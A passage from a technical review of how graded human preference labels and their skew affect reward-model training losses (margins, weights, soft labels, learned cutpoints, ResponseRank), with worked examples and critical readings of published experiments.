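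Estimates of each annotator's reliability only partly resolve this. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates an average reliability of 0.646 for MultiPref's annotators, most of whom score between 0.5 and 0.8. Its estimates for HelpSteer2's smaller group of annotators range from 0.479 to 0.699. The lowest MultiPref scores mostly belong to people who labelled very few pairs, so those estimates are unstable. A low score may also reflect difficult pairs or unusual tastes rather than carelessness.

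In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) face a similar problem with prompts. Their method learns a number for each prompt that controls how sharply the training loss responds to that prompt's pairs. They note that this number may reflect uncertain annotators, a difficult task, an unclear request or errors in the models they used to estimate it.

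A more direct test would be to collect many new judgements of the pairs with weak labels. If most people chose the same response, the difference would be real and a good reward model should be able to learn it. If their choices split evenly, no model could predict them well, and the developer would still have to ask people for their reasons to find out whether they were indifferent or had opposing tastes.

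## What skewed labels do to the training loss in theory

A developer who keeps strength labels has to decide how to use them in the loss, and Lambert notes that no standard method has emerged. The main options are a loss margin, a loss weight, a soft label and learned cutpoints. Each changes a different part of the loss, so label skew affects each one differently.

### Four losses and one example

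In the table below, g is the score gap and σ is the logistic function. The last column gives the gap at which the gradient of a pair's loss is zero.

| Use of the label | Loss for one pair | Gradient with respect to g | Gap with no push |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (binarised) | −log σ(g) | σ(g) − 1 | None |
| Loss margin m | −log σ(g − m) | σ(g − m) − 1 | None |
| Loss weight w | −w log σ(g) | w[σ(g) − 1] | None |
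| Soft label p | −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g) | σ(g) − p | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
| Cutpoints l and u | −log[σ(g − l) − σ(g − u)] | σ(g − l) + σ(g − u) − 1 | (l + u) / 2 |

Training with a loss margin or a loss weight tends to widen the score gap in every pair for as long as it lasts. When the loss uses a soft label or a pair of cutpoints instead, the label sets a target for the gap, and training pulls the scores back together if they overshoot it.

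Suppose, for illustration, that annotators compare 1,000 pairs and call the chosen response "slightly better" in 700, "better" in 220 and "much better" in 80. Under the plain loss, pairs with the same score gap have the same gradient magnitude with respect to the scores. If all 1,000 pairs have the same gap, the three levels therefore contribute 70%, 22% and 8% of the total gradient magnitude.

### Loss margins

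Touvron and colleagues added a loss margin to the training of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, so that it would score clearly different responses further apart. They tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure", and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Wang and colleagues used 1, 2 and 3 for the three grades in HelpSteer2-Preference. At a gap of 1, those three margins have this effect on the example:

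| Label | Share of pairs | Loss margin | Push per pair | Share of total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 70% | 1 | 0.500 | 60% |
| Better | 22% | 2 | 0.731 | 28% |
| Much better | 8% | 3 | 0.881 | 12% |

The margins offset only a little of the skew. Meta's smaller set of margins would offset less, giving shares of 64%, 25% and 11%. The effect also depends on how well the model already ranks the pairs. With margins of 1, 2 and 3, the shares are 68%, 23% and 9% at a gap of −1, and 46%, 32% and 22% at a gap of 3.

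The gradient of the loss with respect to a pair's reward difference never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however large the margin. If the model ranks a pair badly wrong, the gradient is already close to 1 without a margin, so a margin can add almost nothing. Margins therefore make the most difference on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

With a margin of 3, the loss also keeps widening the score gap after it reaches 3. At that point, the gradient with respect to the gap still has a magnitude of 0.5, the same as the plain loss gives for two equal scores, and it shrinks only gradually as the gap grows.

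Skew towards the weakest label on Meta's scale reduces the margin's effect, because "negligibly better / unsure" has a margin of 0, which leaves the plain loss. That label became more common as the Llama 2 project went on, so the margin changed the loss for a shrinking share of new pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta later removed the margin because its benefit diminished as the data grew. Weaker labels may have contributed to the diminishing benefit, but the paper doesn't examine the cause.

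### Loss weights

Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the whole loss by the strength label instead. They explain a weight of 3 as equivalent to drawing the same pair three times. Weights change each level's share by the same amount at every gap, so a developer can choose how much of the skew to remove:

| Weights | Slightly better | Better | Much better | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
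| 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 22% | 8% | 1,000 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 51% | 32% | 17% | 828 |
| 1, 3, 10 | 32% | 31% | 37% | 437 |

The last column shows the cost. An average that relies heavily on a few observations is noisier than one that counts them all equally. Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

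For weights of 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 700 + 440 + 240 = 1,380 and the sum of squares is 700 + 880 + 720 = 2,300. Dividing the square of the sum by the sum of squares gives an effective sample size of 828, or 83% of the pairs. Weights of 1, 3 and 10 reduce the effective sample size to 44%. Weights of about 1, 3.2 and 8.75 would give the three labels equal shares of the total weight and reduce the effective sample size to 49%.

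The formula assumes that every pair is equally noisy, but Wang and colleagues argue that annotators make more errors on slight preferences, so a loss that counts strong preferences more heavily should be less affected by mistakes. Suppose that annotators name the wrong winner in 30% of "slightly better" pairs, 10% of "better" pairs and 2% of "much better" pairs. Wrong labels then account for 23% of the total weight under the plain loss, 19% with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and 14% with weights of 1, 3 and 10.

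Moderate weights look like a reasonable tradeoff in this example, since they cut the influence of wrong labels by a fifth and the effective sample by 17%. The steeper weights cut the influence of wrong labels by about two-fifths but shrink the effective sample by more than half. They also give 80 pairs more than a third of the total weight. If many of the winning responses in those pairs share an irrelevant feature, such as a bulleted list, the reward model could easily learn to reward it.

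Wang and colleagues compare the two methods by the size of the loss. On a "much better" pair with a gap of 1, a margin of 3 gives a loss of 2.13 and a weight of 3 gives 0.94. They suggest that so high a loss on a correctly ranked pair could lead the model to move away from a correct prediction. But the gradient determines how training changes the scores, and the two gradients are almost the same at that gap:

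| Score gap | Push, plain loss | Push, margin of 3 | Push, weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 2.858 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 2.193 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.807 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.142 |

A weight and a margin both widen the gap in every row, so a margin can harm a correct ranking only through changes that training makes for other pairs. The more important difference is in the outer rows, where a weight concentrates training on strong preferences that the model ranks wrongly, while a margin keeps training the model on those it already ranks well.

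Margins and weights can even produce opposite rankings. Suppose that 73 annotators call response A slightly better and 27 call response B much better. The plain loss fits a score gap of about 1 in favour of A. Margins of 1 and 3 give A a lead of 1.55, slightly less than the 1.64 it would have if B's supporters had also said "slightly better". With weights of 1 and 3, A's supporters count for 73 and B's for 81, so the model scores B higher. Weighting suits a developer who thinks that strong preferences should count for more, but it also gives extra influence to annotators who use strong words freely.

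### Soft labels

A soft label converts each strength level into a target probability. *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example targets for a four-level scale. With the highest three of these values, the example becomes:

| Label | Target probability | Implied gap | Push at a gap of 1 | Share of total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.019 | 23% |
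| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.119 | 46% |
| Much better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.219 | 31% |

The same increase in target probability adds more to the implied score gap as the probability approaches 1. Moving from 0.75 to 0.85 adds 0.64 to the gap, and moving from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 1.21. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by starting from a measured difference in quality, m, and setting the target probability to σ(γm), so that the implied gap is exactly γm.

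The developer has to choose γ, and Kim and colleagues choose it by accuracy on held-out pairs. A γ of 0 makes every target 50%, and a very large γ makes every target nearly 100%, which is effectively binarising. They also point out that the ordinary loss is the soft-label loss with a target of 100%, which the model can match only with an infinite gap. A lower target therefore records strength and also protects against overfitting.

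The "slightly better" pairs have a small share in the table because a gap of 1 is already close to their target of 1.10, not because soft labels remove the skew. At a gap of 0, roughly where a new reward model starts, these pairs supply 61% of the push, and the other two levels supply 27% and 12.5%.

Skew also affects the gaps a model learns before it can tell strong preferences from weak ones. A model that can identify the better response, but not how much better it is, does best by fitting the average target. In the example this is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.95 = 0.788, which implies a gap of 1.31. With equal numbers of pairs at each level, the average would be 0.85 and the gap 1.73. The most common label thus pulls the learned gap toward its own target, and the model underestimates strong preferences until it learns what distinguishes them.

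### Learned cutpoints

The three methods above require the developer to assign a number to "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* instead uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, to learn the boundaries between levels. As in Rao and Kupper's model of ties, the label depends on the gap the annotator perceives, and each level covers a range of gaps.

The three-level example needs two cutpoints, a and b. A perceived gap between 0 and a produces "slightly better", one between a and b produces "better", and one above b produces "much better". The probability of a label with lower limit l and upper limit u is σ(g − l) − σ(g − u), and the loss is the negative log of this probability. The full version in the paper adds a middle level for responses that are about equal.

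On a "slightly better" or "better" pair, training moves the gap towards the middle of the range for that label. The range for the strongest label has no upper limit, so its loss has the same gradient as a loss with a margin, as a win does in Rao and Kupper's model. Here the margin is b. For the strongest label, ordinal regression is therefore the same as the Llama 2 method with a margin learned from the data.

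Skew determines where the cutpoints go. Suppose that the reward model is untrained and gives every pair a gap of 0. The cutpoints that best reproduce shares of 70%, 22% and 8% are then 1.73 and 3.18, whereas equal shares would put them at 0.69 and 1.61. A common label gets a wide range. With cutpoints of 1.73 and 3.18, a "slightly better" pair has its target at 0.87, so at a gap of 1 it pulls the scores slightly together:

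| Loss | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| Loss margins of 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Loss weights of 1, 2, 3 | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Loss weights of 1, 3, 10 | 32% | 31% | 37% |
| Soft labels of 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 23% | 46% | 31% |
| Cutpoints at 1.73 and 3.18 | 16% | 53% | 30% |

The table gives each level's share of the total push at a gap of 1, ignoring direction.

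Cutpoints have an advantage over fixed margins and soft labels when skew comes from a habit that all annotators share. If everyone becomes more cautious and requires twice the difference between responses for each label, the cutpoints can double while the scores stay the same. With a fixed margin or soft label, the weaker labels would count as evidence of smaller differences. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tested this by shifting labels one level, and the reward models performed about as well as before.

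However, one set of cutpoints can correct only for habits that annotators share. If one vendor's annotators write "better" where another's write "much better", the learned cutpoints will be a compromise that suits neither group. Cutpoints also cannot recover a distinction that annotators never recorded.

The position of a rarely used cutpoint is also uncertain. With all gaps at 0, the upper cutpoint is b = ln((2 − s) / s), where s is the share of "much better" labels. For small s, the standard error of b is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of such pairs:

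| "Much better" pairs among 1,000 | Estimated cutpoint b | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.18 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 5.29 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 7.60 | 1.00 |
| 0 | Infinite | Undefined |

In the example, the lower cutpoint has a standard error of only 0.06, because 300 labels lie above it and 700 below. But even 80 pairs are enough to estimate a single cutpoint fairly well. It is harder to learn from those 80 pairs which features make a response much better, and learned cutpoints don't make that easier.

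Assuming that strength means the same in both directions helps a little. The paper proves that if swapping the two responses only reverses the label, the cutpoints must be mirror images around zero. Each cutpoint can then be estimated from strong labels for either response, and a seven-level scale needs three cutpoints instead of six. The assumption is wrong if annotators favour the response on one side of the screen, but mirrored cutpoints still did better in most of the paper's comparisons.

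### Why cutpoints need a penalty

Cutpoints and scores can grow together without limit. Suppose a "better" pair has a gap of 2 and the cutpoints around it are 1 and 3. The model gives the label a probability of 46%. If every score and cutpoint doubles, the gap is 4, the cutpoints are 2 and 6, and the probability rises to 76%. Multiplying the original numbers by five raises it to 99%. The loss keeps falling even though the pair stays in the same position relative to the cutpoints.

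*Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that if some solution puts every training pair in its correct range, scaling it up always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. The loss on a pair outside its correct range grows in proportion to the scale, so on data with errors the scores would eventually stop growing, though possibly only once they are very large.

The paper adds λ times the sum of the squared cutpoints to the loss to prevent this growth. The penalty also limits the scores, because they have to fit between the cutpoints. Without it, both cutpoints and scores kept growing in a training run on HelpSteer3. Values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best. Lower values made training unstable, and values above 10 constrained the cutpoints too much.

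The penalty pulls hardest on the largest cutpoint, which marks the start of the strongest level. If labels are skewed so that this level is rare, few pairs constrain the cutpoint, and its final position depends partly on the developer's choice of λ. Ordinal regression therefore removes the need to choose a number for each level, but the developer has to tune λ instead.

The outer cutpoints were also the last to settle in the paper's training runs. With λ at 0.1, they moved in sudden jumps, and the researchers excluded model versions saved during a jump because the scores were unreliable. The researchers suggest that the model learns moderate distinctions before extreme ones. Part of the delay could also come from calculating each cutpoint as the previous one plus a positive amount, since an outer cutpoint then can't settle until the inner ones have.

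### Earlier models of graded comparisons

Statisticians combined ordinal regression with preference learning decades ago. Rao and Kupper used two cutpoints in 1967, Gerhard Tutz extended the Bradley–Terry model to ordered responses in 1986, and Alan Agresti compared two types of model for ordinal paired comparisons in 1992. *Beyond Binary Preferences* nevertheless says that nobody had applied ordinal regression to preference learning, and describes itself as the first principled mathematical framework for using graded preferences to train reward models.

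The claim is easier to defend if it covers only neural reward models with several grades of preference, but even then it needs qualification. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, had already published a probability model and a theory for training on graded labels. Their model uses soft labels and, unlike a cutpoint model, doesn't specify how likely an annotator is to choose each level. They considered extending Rao and Kupper's model to five levels but decided against it because the extra parameters would be hard to tune. The newer paper contributes a way to learn those parameters along with the reward model and keep them stable.

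*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies ordered levels to each response instead of to the pair. Its reward model assigns a probability to each possible rating of a response, and the chance that A beats B is the chance that A's rating is higher. A loss based only on this chance still moves the chosen response towards the top rating and the rejected one towards the bottom. The paper therefore adds labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each response, which confine its rating to part of the scale. This keeps two good responses close together and a good and a bad one far apart. The method avoids skewed strength labels, but it would have a similar problem if annotators called nearly every response "good".

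### When every pair has the same label

In the most extreme case of skew, every chosen response is labeled "slightly better". The labels then contain no information about differences in strength, but three of the four methods still change the training.

A loss margin stretches the scores. Suppose that many people judge the same pair, a share p of them choose A, and every judgement has the same margin m. The loss is smallest when the two groups push equally hard:

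p × σ(m − g) = (1 − p) × σ(m + g).

If m is 0, the solution is the ordinary Bradley–Terry gap. Larger margins give these fitted gaps:

| True gap | Margin of 0 | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 3.54 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.96 | 5.95 |

The fitted gap depends only on the vote share and the margin, so the labels add no information about strength. The order of the responses stays the same, but the ratios between the gaps change. A true gap of 3 is three times as large as a gap of 1, but with a margin of 3 the fitted gaps are 5.95 and 3.54, a ratio of about 1.7. In reinforcement learning, minor preferences would therefore count for more relative to major ones, which is the opposite of what a developer who collects strength labels wants.

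Touvron and colleagues observed a related change in Llama 2, even though its labels were not identical. The margin pushed reward scores towards two extremes, and larger margins did so more strongly. They warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this shift.

Giving every comparison the same loss weight has less effect, because it multiplies every gradient by the same number and so doesn't change the best scores. In simple gradient descent, a weight of 3 is the same as tripling the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Many developers, including Wang and colleagues, use the AdamW optimiser, which divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients and so cancels most of this effect.

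The same applies to datasets that are skewed but not uniform. In the example, weights of 1, 2 and 3 average 1.38, and margins of 1, 2 and 3 more than double the average push at a gap of 1. An experiment that compares losses at a single learning rate may therefore partly measure the effect of step size.

Identical soft labels give every pair the same target. If the target is 0.75, training pushes the model to score every winner 1.10 above the loser, whether the responses differ by a fatal error or a misplaced comma. Identical labels can also conflict when responses appear in several pairs. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a target gap of 1.10, the three targets can't all be met, because the third gap must equal the sum of the other two. The best fit is about 0.76 for the first two gaps and 1.51 for the third.

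With learned cutpoints, an unused level gets either no range or one that starts at infinity. Without a penalty, the loss becomes the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which is appropriate when strength labels are uninformative.

Most skewed datasets are far from this extreme. Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is, and it sets an upper limit on how much information the label can carry. Three equally common levels have an entropy of 1.58 bits. The 70/22/8 example has 1.13 bits, or 71% of that maximum, while shares of 95%, 4% and 1% would have 0.32 bits. Some of the entropy is noise, so the useful information is smaller in every case.

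### Whether finer labels reduce overfitting

Liu and colleagues prove that, under one main assumption, finer labels can't make a reward model more prone to overfitting and may make it less so. They measure this tendency by Rademacher complexity. To calculate it, one gives each of the losses on n training pairs a random plus or minus sign and finds the model in the chosen family that makes their sum largest. The complexity is this largest sum, averaged over many random signs and datasets and divided by n. A family that can match random signs well can also fit random errors in the labels.

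This matters because of a standard result in learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss on new pairs ≤ training loss + 2 × Rademacher complexity + √(ln(1/δ) / n).

The theorem compares binary labels with graded labels, which are numbers from 0 to 1. Suppose that 80% of people prefer response A. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If annotators can also declare a tie, labeled 0.5, and they answer "tie" 40% of the time and "A" 60% of the time, the average label is still 0.8 but the variance is only 0.06. With five levels spaced 0.25 apart, the variance can fall to 0.01.

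A binary label is thus a finer label with a coin toss added. The proof relies on the soft-label loss being linear in the label, so removing the coin toss leaves the expected loss unchanged. Removing it also can't raise the largest total that a model can reach on average. Rademacher complexity is therefore lowest for the true population share, highest for binary labels, and in between for any graded scale, though the values can be equal. The result also covers DPO and a version of the hinge loss, another common classification loss. It doesn't cover Llama 2's margin loss, which is nonlinear in the label.

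The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It also requires unbiased labels, meaning the average label for each pair must equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. Skew alone doesn't violate this requirement. If 75% of people would prefer the chosen response in most pairs, then labels of 0.75 for those pairs are accurate, and the theorem applies.

Skew from caution biases the reward gap that the soft-label loss fits. Suppose that 95% of people prefer A, but annotators avoid strong words and all answer "slightly better", which is coded as 0.75. The loss then fits a gap of 1.10 instead of 2.94, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't correct it. Binary labels are noisier, but their average gets closer to the true preference rate as they accumulate. The squared error of the cautious label is (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.04, however many annotators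 give it. A single binary label has a slightly higher average squared error, 0.0475, but the average of two binary labels has a lower one, 0.024.

When the bias is smaller, graded labels keep their advantage over more judgements. If the true share is 85%, the label of 0.75 has a squared error of 0.01, and it takes 13 binary judgements to do better. Reward models learn from similar pairs as well as repeated ones, so a large dataset can reduce noise in much the same way. In theory, graded labels should help most when data are scarce, and biased ones could become worse than binary labels as the dataset grows.

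Unbiased labels also require annotators to estimate what share of people prefer each response, rather than report how strongly they prefer one themselves. Suppose 75% of people prefer A, and everyone honestly marks their own favourite as "slightly better". Three-quarters of the labels are worth 0.75 and a quarter are worth 0.25, so the average is 0.625. The fitted gap is then 0.51, less than half the correct 1.10, because disagreement enters the loss twice, through the value of each label and through the split between annotators.

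Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. Annotators who followed this instruction perfectly would all give A the same label, even those who preferred B, because they would be estimating other people's opinions. A cautious annotator could still estimate 75% when the true share is 95%.

The researchers' experiments can't show how much such bias matters, because they generated labels that satisfy the assumption. They used a large reward model to assign each pair a preference probability. These probabilities clustered near 1, so the researchers rescaled them to peak at 0.6–0.7, in line with the many weak preferences in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. They then drew graded and binary labels with the rescaled probability as their average. The resulting labels were skewed towards weak preferences but unbiased,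 unlike labels from annotators who avoid the ends of a scale.

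## Training experiments that use strength labels

Researchers have trained reward models with loss margins, loss weights, soft labels and learned cutpoints. Most gains over the plain Bradley–Terry loss are between zero and two percentage points, and most experiments ran each method only once.

### Loss margins

In 2023, Touvron and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model. Average accuracy on held-out comparisons was 62.5% with no loss margin, 63.0% with small margins (up to 1) and 62.9% with large margins (up to 3). The large margins raised accuracy on clear pairs, slightly lowered it on the closest pairs, and split the reward scores into two clusters.

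A half-point difference could be due to chance, even on a large test set. If Meta tested on 14,000 pairs, 1,000 from each weekly batch, and two models disagreed on a tenth of them, a half-point lead would mean that one model was right on 735 of those 1,400 pairs and the other on 665. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time. This calculation accounts only for the choice of test pairs, and retraining with the data in a different random order could also change the result.

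Meta dropped the margin in 2024 because its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no figures. More data could reduce the benefit by giving the reward model more related comparisons from which to infer strength, but weaker labels or better language models could also reduce it. Without a comparison that changes only the amount of data, the cause remains unclear.

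*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a somewhat larger gain from a smaller experiment. It compares the plain loss with a margin loss on 31,000 role-playing examples, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The test set has 500 questions with 5 to 10 responses each. The margin loss raised accuracy on pairs from 70.4% to 71.0%, and from 73.8% to 75.3% when the researchers added an equal amount of general preference data.

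The gain therefore grew as the data doubled, the opposite of what Meta found, though even the larger dataset was tiny compared with Meta's. The two tests also used different labels. In the role-playing data, annotators marked each response as good, normal or bad, but did not state how much better one response was than another. The paper gives one result per method and doesn't report how much results vary between runs.

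### Loss weights

In the best-known comparison of margins and weights, from October 2024, Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the 6,766 training pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories; the overall score is the average of the four accuracies. They also repeated the comparison starting from a regression model they had already trained to predict separate helpfulness ratings.

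| Starting model | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Loss margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Loss weight | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression model | Loss margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
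| Regression model | Loss weight | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Weighting the loss by the strength labels gave the highest score from both starting points, about one point above the plain loss each time. The regression model had scored 93.0 before this extra training, and only the weighted loss improved on that score. Wang and colleagues conclude that weighting the loss is the best way to use the strength labels.

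The evidence for that conclusion is thin. In the first comparison, the weighted model gained 3.2 points on Chat-Hard and 2.7 on Safety but lost 1.9 on Reasoning. Most of its overall lead comes from the Chat-Hard gain, which amounts to about 15 of that category's 456 pairs. Some of the correct answers in that category come from GPT-4 instead of people. The second comparison supports the first, but it used the same pairs and benchmark.

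Weights can also enlarge the training steps, which could confound comparisons between the losses. This is less of a concern because Wang and colleagues searched for a suitable learning rate for each loss, and in the first comparison they chose a lower rate for the weighted loss than for the plain one.

The HelpSteer2 experiment also tested weights on labels with little skew. Weighting raised the share of "much better" pairs in the total weight from 21% to about 35% and reduced the effective sample size by 16%. In a dataset with only 2% "much better" labels, weighting would make training rely far more on a few pairs, and the experiment doesn't show whether weighting would still help there.

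Wang and colleagues' highest score, 94.1, was the best of more than 140 models on RewardBench's leaderboard on 1 October 2024. The model that achieved it combined the weighted loss with ExPO, which extends the change from the regression model to the final model further in the same direction. Wang and colleagues did not try ExPO with the other losses, so the 0.4 points it added are not evidence about strength labels.

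### Learned cutpoints

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests six ways of handling strength labels on three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Two of the methods use ordinal regression to learn cutpoints on the gap between the two responses' scores. One mirrors the cutpoints around zero, and the other lets them differ between the two directions. A third method, the all-threshold loss, also learns cutpoints but doesn't assign a probability to each label. It adds a penalty for every cutpoint that the score gap falls on the wrong side of, so a prediction three levels off is penalized more than a prediction one level off.

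The table gives each model's average accuracy on RewardBench, followed by its accuracy on RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics, code and safety.

| Training data and base model | Loss margin | Loss weight | Soft label | Mirrored cutpoints | Free cutpoints | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 / 65.7 | 75.7 / 62.1 | 72.2 / 58.8 | 84.3 / 65.1 | 80.9 / 61.6 | 82.0 / 65.8 |
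| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 / 60.7 | 80.0 / 63.0 | 69.4 / 53.5 | 77.9 / 64.7 | 76.7 / 58.0 | 78.3 / 60.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 / 62.5 | 78.1 / 60.5 | 80.7 / 62.7 | 76.8 / 63.7 | 77.7 / 57.3 | 79.2 / 61.4 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.1 / 67.3 | 80.5 / 67.1 | 80.7 / 67.6 | 76.5 / 66.6 | 76.4 / 64.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 / 62.0 | 75.6 / 58.4 | 69.9 / 58.3 | 74.9 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 60.8 | 68.7 / 56.5 |
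| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 / 60.9 | 73.0 / 60.7 | 70.0 / 58.7 | 76.4 / 61.5 | 68.5 / 56.3 | 67.4 / 55.3 |
| Mean | 75.4 / 62.8 | 76.8 / 62.0 | 73.8 / 59.9 | 78.5 / 63.8 | 75.1 / 60.1 | 75.3 / 60.7 |

Mirrored cutpoints have the highest mean on both benchmarks and the best result in 7 of the 12 comparisons. On average, they beat the three older methods by 1.7 to 4.7 points on RewardBench and by 1.0 to 3.9 points on RM-Bench. Their average lead over the best older method in each row is only about 0.2 points on either benchmark. This comparison favours the older methods because it takes the best of three noisy results, but it shows that no method wins reliably.

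The table only partly supports Wang and colleagues' preference for weights over margins. Weights beat margins in five of six cases on RewardBench, the benchmark Wang and colleagues used, but in only two of six on RM-Bench.

All these results come from a single random seed. The researchers tuned the cutpoint penalty λ for each base model and dataset, but used fixed values for each level in the margin, weight and soft-label methods. The paper plots the learned cutpoints during training but gives no table of final values, so their spacing is hard to compare with the 1, 2 and 3 that developers usually assign by hand.

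The table also has no row for the plain loss, so it can't show whether using strength labels is better than discarding them. A separate analysis makes that comparison for Llama trained on HelpSteer2. The model trained with the plain loss ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly, and the model with mirrored cutpoints ranked 282 wrongly, which is 35% fewer. This is by far the largest gain over discarding strength labels in any of these experiments, but it is hard to reconcile with the main results. With 282 errors, the cutpoint model would be right on 91% of RewardBench's pairs, but the table gives 84.3% for the same method, base model and dataset. Averaging by category can't explain a difference this large, so the counts may come from a different version of the model.

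In the same analysis, the researchers report that errors became less severe. When the plain model scored the wrong response higher, the gap averaged 3.83, compared with 0.50 for the cutpoint model. The researchers argue that such small errors would do less harm to a language model in training. But the penalty on cutpoints keeps all of the cutpoint model's scores in a narrow range, while the plain loss keeps widening the gaps between scores. Dividing all the plain model's scores by eight would shrink its average error to about 0.48 without changing any rankings. To show that errors became less severe, the researchers would have to compare each model's gaps on wrongly ranked pairs with its typical gap on correctly ranked ones.

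The researchers also tested whether developers could train a reward model in the usual way and add cutpoints afterwards. They froze models trained with weights, margins and soft labels, fitted cutpoints to the models' score gaps, and predicted the labels of 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs. They compared these predictions with those of a model that had learned its scores and cutpoints together. The last row below is an extra comparison that shows the result of predicting 0 for every pair, calculated from the label shares of the whole dataset.

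| Method | Average error in levels | Exact label | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weight, cutpoints added later | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Loss margin, cutpoints added later | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, cutpoints added later | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Mirrored cutpoints, learned together | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Always 0 | 1.40 | 22% | 55% |

Learning the scores and cutpoints together clearly worked best, but all three alternatives did worse than giving every pair the same label. The cutpoint model's lead over that constant answer, 8 points on exact labels and 17 within one level, is therefore a better measure of what it learned about strength than its lead over the alternatives. It got 60.2% of labels exactly right on its training pairs, twice its rate on new pairs, so much of what it learned about strength didn't generalize to new pairs.

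### Ranking comparisons by strength

Margins, weights and soft labels give "much better" the same value whichever annotator chose it, and shared cutpoints rely on a similar assumption. ResponseRank, which Kaufmann and colleagues published in December 2025, avoids this by using only the order of strength labels within a group, such as the labels from one annotator. If a cautious annotator calls one preference "clear" and another "slight", ResponseRank trains the reward model to give the first a larger score gap. It does not compare either label with a bolder annotator's "clear".

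Training works on small rankings of comparisons. The method sorts the comparisons in a group from strongest to weakest and puts an artificial item with a fixed value of 0 at the bottom. It then adjusts the reward model to make that order probable under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. For one clear preference with a score gap of g₁ and one slight preference with a gap of g₂, the probability of the right order is

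P = [e^(g₁) / (e^(g₁) + e^(g₂) + 1)] × [e^(g₂) / (e^(g₂) + 1)].

Each factor is the chance of picking the next item in the ranking from those that remain, and the 1 in each denominator is e⁰, for the artificial item. If the gaps are 2 for the clear preference and 1 for the slight one, the loss, −log P, is 0.72. If the reward model swaps the two gaps, the loss is 1.53. The plain Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases, because it adds up a separate loss for each pair. The artificial item at 0 makes the ResponseRank loss depend on the direction of each preference, since a comparison with a negative gap would rank below it. If a group contains only one comparison, the ResponseRank loss equals the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

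Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To imitate ordinary data collection, they randomly picked one of the four annotations for each training pair and ignored ties. They repeated every experiment with 30 random seeds, each with its own split into training and test pairs. The table shows mean scores, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

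| Loss and source of strength | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 78.4 (2.3) | 52.6 (2.7) |
| Ranking by random strength | 76.3 (2.9) | 47.7 (4.5) |
| Ranking by response time | 74.0 (5.2) | 47.2 (5.2) |
| Ranking by stated strength | 79.2 (2.2) | 53.2 (3.2) |
| Ranking by annotator agreement | 80.0 (2.0) | 55.6 (2.3) |

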